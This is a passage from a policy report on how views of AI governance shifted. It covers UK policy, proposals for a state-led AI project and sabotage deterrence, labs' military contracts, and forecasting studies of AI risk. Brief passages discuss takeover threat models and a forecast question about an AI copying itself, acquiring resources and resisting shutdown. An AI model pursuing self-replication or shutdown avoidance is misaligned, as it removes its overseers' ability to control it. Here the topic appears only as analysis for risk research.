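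Burnham changed his tone on November 30. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and quoted a letter the institute had sent him the day before, in which it warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute called this conclusion highly uncertain. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature showed that AI tools had been used.

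He also told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But Burnham had already put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency in September, so the letter and the attack can at most have strengthened a view he already held. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

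Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the wrong hands, but he offered no British law to match it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) names only one bill, the cybersecurity bill, which mainly puts duties on essential services, data centers and IT providers. The compact requires little of the government for now, because leaders would not sign it until November 2027 and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

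### Why Washington moved faster

The US government did not pass a frontier AI law in 2026 either, but it acted quickly because the companies were on its territory and it could use existing powers, such as export controls, against them. The EU also had powers, but the Commission has to gather information before it can fine anyone. The UK had neither kind of power over frontier developers. Most of them are based in the US or China, as the Commons committee pointed out, and the AI Security Institute can test a model only if its developer agrees.

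British ministers could reasonably worry that a company would keep its best models out of a fairly small market to avoid a strict law, though companies have made such threats before without carrying them out, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did over the EU's AI Act in 2023. A British law could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, wherever it was trained, but it could not easily force an American company to hand over a model against US government orders.

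European governments did move faster when the evidence concerned a familiar danger. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent. The UK banned making such images, and the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material to the Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules. Both could see the victims and already had laws against similar conduct. The UK's amendments to its cybersecurity bill after the summer's break-ins followed the same pattern. Like Trump's June order, they dealt mainly with hacking.

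## Who changed their view of a government-led AI project, and why?

In 2026 the US government was deciding which privately built models could go on sale. Some people had wanted it to go much further and lead the development of advanced AI. They often called this a Manhattan Project, after the secret wartime program that made the first atomic bombs, but people have used the name for very different plans. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman then ran, should start a Manhattan Project for AI. That year they founded OpenAI, a private lab. Sam Hammond's 2023 version (section 2) was about safety research. In March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the whole global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

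| Arrangement | What the government does | Who builds the models |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Pays for research | Universities and companies |
| Shared computing | Gives researchers chips, data and cloud access they could not afford | Whoever gets access |
| Contracted national effort | Directs and pays private labs, much as it does the makers of fighter jets | Companies, for the government |
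| Classified state project | Employs the scientists and keeps the work secret | The government |
| State control of private labs | Orders companies to withhold, change or hand over models | Companies, on the government's terms |

A person can consistently support public funding for AI and oppose a classified project. Some people who seem to have changed their minds were discussing different arrangements at different times.

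### Aschenbrenner's case for a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay series called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US would have "some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government would not have to nationalize the labs and could deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

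He gave four main reasons:

- **Command.** Superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and no chief executive should control it alone. Courts, elections and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, he wrote, while the labs' own special governance structures failed their first test.
- **Security.** China will try to steal the models' weights, and a private company probably can't stop a determined superpower. He thought this reason was enough by itself.
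- **Safety.** When AI begins to improve itself, someone will have to decide within days whether to delay a training run while a rival catches up. He compared this to fighting a war and thought regulation would be too slow.
- **Diplomacy.** A clear American lead would let Washington offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up projects of their own.

The security argument is the strongest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project might work, also says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though it warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. The argument about command is weaker. Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals being able to refuse illegal orders, but he also says that a lab's chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most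 of them. A president whose soldiers were AI systems would likewise not depend on people who could refuse.

Aschenbrenner says he believes in the private sector and would almost never recommend heavy government involvement. He "used to apply this same framework to AGI," he says, but changed his mind after joining an AI lab. What he saw there, especially the poor security, convinced him that startups could not handle superintelligence. This is first-hand evidence on the question he changed his mind about. He also had reasons to think badly of OpenAI, his former employer, which fired him in April 2024. He says it fired him for showing a safety document to outside experts, which OpenAI considered a leak. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. The fund gave him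 an interest in persuading people that AGI was near, but less of an interest in a government merger of the labs, which could easily hurt their investors.

He insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project would happen whether or not anyone wanted it. But he also called it the only sane option, so he was clearly arguing for it too. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply by someone who works at an AI startup, disputes the prediction. A secret project makes sense if there is one difficult step that a rival can't copy, as there was with the bomb, and the writer looks for such a step in AI. The writer rules out the software that turns a model into a working agent, because their own company built some in a few months with a few engineers. If the difficult step is making advanced chips, the US can protect its lead by restricting exports,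 and it has done so without taking over any lab.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model "autonomously hacking critical systems", to make Washington take AI seriously. The Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face came close to that in 2026. Officials reacted to Mythos within weeks, but they restricted who could use the models and left the labs to compete. His deadline for a government-led project is 2028, so the prediction could still come true.

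### The commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan government body that advises Congress on China, made a similar proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission listed this first among its ten most important recommendations, and all 12 members approved the report.

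The plan was more modest than its name. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before other customers'. In the table's terms, the plan is public funding with priority access to equipment, and perhaps the start of a contracted national effort. The recommendation doesn't mention who would own the models, how to make them safe, or how to keep China from stealing them, although theft was Aschenbrenner's best reason for involving the state.

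The commission's main reason was rivalry with China, which it was created to study. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China at a time when neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation, so party alignment explains little. Commercial interest may have contributed, since Helberg was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Critics said the evidence behind the proposal was thin, and Congress did not create the program.

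### Why a state race might invite sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks's summary of it, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, has a short section against an "AI Manhattan Project".

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a US attempt to build superintelligence would endanger China whether the US lost control of it or kept control and became able to dominate everyone. China would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the US would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically attacking a data center. Knowing this, neither government should try to build superintelligence. They call this idea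 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A Manhattan Project for AI would defeat its own purpose. Its data centers would be easy to find. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival nations, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Protecting the project against a superpower would also take so much time and money that the US might lose its lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the state must provide that level of security, while Hendrycks calls it a daunting task that matters less than keeping models away from terrorists. This is probably their main factual disagreement.

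Only the argument's points about clearances and the cost of security are specific to a government project. The rest is a case against racing for dominance in general, and it applies about as much to the companies' plans as to the commission's. A Chinese planner who feared American superintelligence would hardly care whether OpenAI or the Pentagon owned the data center.

It's also unclear whether sabotage would work. Nuclear deterrence is stable because neither side can destroy all of the other's weapons, so retaliation is nearly certain. Commenters on Hendrycks's post pointed out that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the US has dozens of large data center campuses. Suppose an American project leads by six months and each successful attack delays it by two weeks. China would need about 13 successes to erase the lead, while American defenses improved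 after each one. A country could also build underground, and outsiders might not know when a project had become dangerous.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such a regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are poor models for the US and China. Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran and North Korea were much weaker than their attackers, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

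*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race, partly because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that once projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles. A government might then have to choose between firing on a data center, with a risk of nuclear war, and letting its rival finish. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope governments can reduce this danger by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, opening data centers to some inspection and building them far from cities. Each of these measures requires cooperation between governments that the theory assumes are afraid of each other.

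Wang's conduct shows how easily a company can agree with this argument and still race. In January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Three months after the paper came out he joined Meta, where he went on to lead the new Superintelligence Labs. He didn't break any promise, since the paper opposes a state's bid for dominance, but commercial interest explains his career better than the paper does.

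### Schmidt before and after

Schmidt's name on the paper surprised some people because he had spent years urging the US to beat China at AI. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens its final report, Schmidt and Robert Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They wanted $40 billion to expand federal AI research and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead.

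The commission proposed public funding and shared computing. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked Congress to double non-defense AI research spending each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also proposed a national research infrastructure of cloud computing, test facilities and training data, partly because Schmidt and Work feared that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs. A council led by the vice president would coordinate policy. Nobody on the commission asked the government to build AGI itself or merge the labs, so Schmidt was not reversing a proposal when he opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2025.

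Some of the caution of 2025 was already in the 2021 testimony, which asked the US to confirm that only people can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to find ways to discuss with its competitors how AI could affect crises. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported the commission's view that the US could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". In July 2022 Schmidt told the Aspen Security Forum that the US and China might need an understanding on AI like the rules that developed around nuclear tests, because one side's preparations could alarm the other into arming itself. That is close to the main idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which came out nearly three years later.

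Eric Schmidt changed his view on one point. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips and treated a larger lead as safer. In 2025 he accepted, in the co-written paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, that a large enough lead could provoke an attack, and that leaving American projects open to sabotage might be safer than making them invulnerable. The rest of the paper continues the commission's program, including more domestic chipmaking and more AI in the military. He kept the goal of competing with China but made an exception for superintelligence.

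The idea of deterrence, which Schmidt had been considering since at least 2022, helps explain why he refined his view, as does progress that made superintelligence seem near enough to need a policy. Rivalry with China can't explain it, since he believed in the rivalry throughout. Schmidt also invests in AI companies and military drones. Merging the labs under government control would be bad for an investor in private ones, but that was also true in 2021, so his investments don't help explain when his view changed.

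### What the Genesis Mission does

In November 2025, a year after the commission's report, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the mission concerns scientific research. The order directs the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents on problems in fields such as energy, biotechnology and materials. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a study of state AI committees, notes that the order lets agencies share federal scientific data with companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

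The order itself provided no new money. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including the main AI labs, and about $320 million for early work. A year later Anthropic alone was committed to spending about 220 times as much within 12 months. The mission doesn't give the government ownership of any company's models, a say over how companies train them or the power to stop a release. The companies are suppliers and partners, and they gain access to valuable data. The mission looks much more like the research infrastructure that Schmidt's commission wanted in 2021 than the race to AGI that the China commission wanted in 2024.

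Official control over AI grew outside a national project, through the June 2026 restrictions on releases and later the Super Intelligence Force. The strongest proposals of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and Dario Amodei's November plan, would let officials stop a dangerous model but not build or own one. A state can therefore gain a good deal of power over AI without a national project, and in 2026 doing so was cheaper and quicker than building one.

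### Military work

Companies moved closer to the state in the same years. In January 2024 OpenAI replaced its usage policy's explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses with a more general rule against harming people or developing weapons. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cybersecurity tools. Altman made rivalry with authoritarian states a main public argument only that July, in a newspaper article. OpenAI later agreed to work on drone defenses with the weapons company Anduril, and by March 2025 it was warning the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri 2025). In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The government work came before the argument about China, so commercial interest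 explains the change better than rivalry with China does.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. In February 2025 it deleted both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that democracies should lead AI development.

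That competition was real in 2018 too, when China had already announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Since then, the market and the administration had changed. Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, its rivals had begun selling AI to the military, and Trump had returned to office two weeks before the deletion. Five months after the deletion, Google received its own AI contract worth up to $200 million. Abiri argues that companies use national security language out of self-interest, to avoid oversight. The order of events at Google fits this argument, although Hassabis may well believe what he wrote. Abiri also notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which would have made a warning about competition more persuasive in 2025 than before.

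Anthropic was more willing to do military work than its reputation suggests. It began offering Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024 and signed a Pentagon contract like the others' in July 2025. Rivalry with China was a sincere reason for this, or at least an old one, since Amodei had long wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China (section 5). But Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

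In early 2026 the Pentagon, rather than Anthropic, changed its position by demanding contracts that allowed any lawful use. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He wrote that AI was vital for defending democracies and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were too unreliable for them. The government then ordered agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

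Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the legal basis of Biden's reporting rules, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. They didn't carry out the threat, but it was the closest the US government came to taking control of a private lab's model for its own use. Amodei noted that officials were calling Anthropic both a danger to security and essential to it.

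Of the three companies, only Anthropic kept a limit after it began to hurt the company, which is good evidence that it believed in the limit. Claude's rise to the top of Apple's app rankings during the dispute and the admiration of many AI researchers partly offset the harm. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted the "lawful use" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

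## What do controlled studies and repeated surveys show about changing minds on AI?

Researchers can avoid the selection bias of famous conversions (section 1) by choosing a group of people in advance, asking everyone the same questions, and seeing whose answers change. Several studies have done something like this with AI, though most asked how dangerous AI is rather than what governments should do about it.

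### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can predict better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity over the rest of the century.

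The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

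Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts are too distant to be proven wrong soon. Their evidence is that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it, because people who understood a real danger better than others might also make extreme forecasts about it.

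The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, that many participants had hardly heard the arguments about AI before and that a couple of months of discussion, with a dozen other questions to answer, was probably too little time to absorb them.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group much more time. It recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their task was to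 find out why they disagreed, not to win the argument.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
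| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the two medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' arguments may not have caused the drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. These three had become a little more hopeful about how society would respond, which is different from thinking the technology was safer.

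The skeptics worked more than twice as long as the other group and raised their median from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group moved by a fifth of its starting median, so the skeptics were not obviously more stubborn. But a change that small gives a skeptic no new reason to support licensing or any other policy.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the result counts against Alexander's explanation. The participants still disagreed even though they had plenty of time and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, both during the project and in surveys afterward.

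The study was too small to show that people in general can't be persuaded. In a group of 11, one change of mind near the middle can move the median forecast. Even if none of the 11 skeptics had changed sides, up to 24% of similar people might do so, at 95% confidence. The institute also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it left out anyone undecided. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement helped find the concerned participants. People from that circle had probably heard the case against their views many times.

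Some features of the study should have made persuasion easier, though. Participants were willing to spend dozens of hours on the subject, had moderators to help them, and were not publicly defending the position of an employer or party. A legislator with a vote next week and donors to keep happy has much less freedom to reconsider. The study is therefore decent evidence that careful argument between committed, well-informed people seldom closes a large gap in their views within two months, but very weak evidence about people who have not yet formed an opinion.

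### What a useful question is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled sooner, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The study compared cruxes on two measures. The value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own belief. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's beliefs.

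A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Someone who expected good news on balance should already have become more optimistic. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and identifies a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

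0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The expected change in either direction is therefore zero, and a useful measure has to capture the size of the change instead. One way to do this is with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of a person's uncertainty, so H(p) is the most that any question could be worth. The concerned participant starts with an entropy of 0.811. The average entropy after the answer is

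0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%) = 0.769

The question removes 0.042, or about 5% of what the oracle would. In the skeptic example, the estimate starts at 1% and becomes 3.37% after a yes or 0.41% after a no, again with a 20% chance of a yes. That question removes about 9% of what the oracle would. These results fit the study's finding that at least half of each group had a question at least 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. So even the good questions would leave at least nine-tenths of the uncertainty.

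The skeptic's question scores higher, although it would move the skeptic by less than 3 percentage points and the concerned participant by up to 19. This is because entropy gives a lot of weight to changes in small probabilities, and a yes would more than triple the skeptic's estimate. Ranking the two questions by percentage points alone would reverse their order.

The answer to a question can inform two people without bringing their views closer. They should expect it to narrow the gap between their estimates only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. This is because each person's current estimate is already an average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and thinks a dangerous test result is 60% likely. The result would raise their estimate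 to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 17.5%. A skeptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks the result is only 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% with it or 0.5% without it. The gap between them, now 24 points, would grow to 24.5 with the result and shrink to 17 without it. An observer who thought the result 35% likely would expect a gap of about 19.6 points.

### The questions that would move each side

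One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the answer should narrow the gap by 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. A yes would give the skeptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, while a no would reassure the concerned group because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities appearing.

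The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came close to this scenario, but it would not settle the question, which also requires a system to resist shutdown outside a controlled environment. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI could meet this condition by keeping spare copies of itself with several cloud companies, or would need to break into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. If the wording stays ambiguous, each side could claim that the same event in 2030 showed it was right.

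Most of the other useful questions could change minds on only one side. The concerned participants mainly wanted to know how research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, would turn out. The skeptics cared more about whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. An impressive alignment result would do little to change the mind of a skeptic who never expected AI systems to turn against people.

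Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were poor cruxes, as was progress in many AI capabilities. People alarmed by a model's skill at mathematics are therefore reacting to something neither group found very informative about catastrophe.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to have noticed something new, though deference to the group may also play a part. Either way, opinions could shift in clusters. Karnofsky's account in section 2 is similar, since he changed his mind partly by learning what the experts he had deferred to actually thought.

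### Agreement about the distant future

Although their headline numbers differed, the skeptics and the concerned group agreed about a lot. Both thought very capable AI would almost certainly arrive this century. They gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. The skeptics spread that danger over the whole period, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. They disagreed mainly about speed, and about whether an advanced AI would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

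Some of the disagreement came from different starting points that no forecast for 2030 could test. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

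The study's definition of catastrophe widened the gap. It would not include a world in which AI took power but left billions of people alive in a working economy. The same reader of the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

People who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe may still support the same policies. One skeptic said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying deserved the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The study did not measure positions on regulation, so it can't show how many others agreed. Ball (section 2) came to support audits while still doubting that AI would turn against humanity, which suggests that such people exist.

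### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and finds that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
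| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

People who trusted the superforecasters on AI now have reason to trust them slightly less on how fast AI improves. The change should be small because the four results largely reflect a single surprise about language models, which makes them weaker evidence than four independent results. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

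Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend, though both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Their accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to how worried they were about long-run threats from AI or anything else, so short-term accuracy can't yet be used to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

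This exercise scored old forecasts rather than surveying the forecasters again. It shows that the superforecasters had reason to expect faster progress, but it can't show whether they changed their minds or whether faster progress made them more afraid. Those who already expected powerful AI by 2100, as nearly all the skeptics in the 2023 study did, could accept every result in the table without changing their estimate of the danger.

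### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to measuring change because it surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth round of questions, which panelists answered in April and May 2026. That round was the first to repeat a question from the opening round, held in the summer of 2025. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

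In 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. To qualify, an AI would have to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in the 2022 tournament, where they gave a 1% chance, against the experts' 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that such AI existed. Four years of evidence may have changed the superforecasters' minds, but the two surveys used different people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

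The panelists answered around the time Anthropic announced Mythos and before the attack on Hugging Face, so the round can't show how forecasters reacted to that attack, the year's most frightening incident. The 2023 study showed that people can agree about when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

Some of the panel's questions ask panelists to predict what the panel as a whole will conclude, so that the institute can score forecasts that no event can settle soon. A change in such an answer could mean that the panelist's own view had moved, or only that the panelist now thought differently about the other panelists' views. According to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an error caused by this kind of wording after readers objected to its report of the early results.

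### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials are closer than forecasters to the people who decide on AI rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of 524 American county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
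|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |

Each survey drew a new sample, so the figures can't show that any particular official changed position. Differences between the samples could produce a false change, but the mix of parties doesn't explain the rise in support, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican and should have supported regulation less. The rise among all officials was statistically significant. The apparent difference between the parties was not significant in the researchers' main analysis, so the narrowing of the gap from 32 points to 16 is less certain than it looks.

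Hatz and colleagues also asked about specific policies, such as a tax on companies that use robots and stronger antitrust laws, and about AI's effects on areas such as jobs and surveillance. The answers hardly changed. Officials became more supportive of regulation in general, but not clearly more supportive of any particular rule. ChatGPT probably made AI seem like a subject the government should deal with, without changing officials' older opinions about taxes and business.

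The survey can't separate the effects of evidence and argument, because the officials who answered in 2023 had seen ChatGPT but also the open letter asking for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and months of worried news coverage. The survey came before Biden's executive order and Trump's promise to repeal it, so few officials would have known of a party line on AI to follow.

The two parties expected much the same effects from AI but differed on most of the policies. Similarly, members of Congress from both parties cited the same evidence about AI but disagreed about whether states should keep their laws (section 7). This suggests that party alignment affects which rules people want more than it affects how much danger they see.

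### Headlines and party labels

Experiments can separate causes that surveys can't, because researchers randomly assign what each person sees. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. The headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

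A few headlines changed how concerned the public was, while months of argument hardly changed the views of committed forecasters. The most likely reason is that most people in the experiments had thought little about AI catastrophe beforehand and so held their views less firmly. But it is easy to report more concern just after reading a headline, and such a report is weak evidence of how someone will feel in a month or whether they will support a law.

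Testing for party alignment requires a different experiment, one that would randomly assign people to read the same AI proposal with Trump's name on it, a leading Democrat's name, or no name, and then compare their answers. Hatz and colleagues cite research on other subjects in which people on a polarized issue tended to adopt their party leaders' view and rely less on the substance of the arguments. If AI policy follows that pattern, an argument that persuades voters today may stop working once the parties have settled on opposite sides. The quarrels among Republicans in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the parties had not yet done so.

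### Scoring what executives write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for change in what technology leaders had published. By "doctrine" he means excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He narrowed a list of 19 executives and investors, including Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, to the seven who had written most on the subject, and chose two texts by each, dating from 2017 to 2025. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

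He labeled individual sentences with codes, for example for calling technology the main engine of progress or for dismissing a concern as scaremongering. Each code counts for one or two points, adjusted for the length of the text. In his worked example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences of a two-point kind and four of a one-point kind. That makes three and two sentences per thousand words, so the score is

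3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8

Ways of answering concerns also add points if they reinforce the doctrine. Sentences that contradict the doctrine, admit a risk or propose a non-technical remedy are totaled separately, and that total is subtracted from the first to give the final score.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai, who runs Google, went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly pro-technology in 2025. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, moved in the opposite direction. Pérez-Urbina connects the general rise to commercial competition, rivalry with China and the new administration's hostility to safety rules. Section 3 gives similar causes for OpenAI's softening over the same period.

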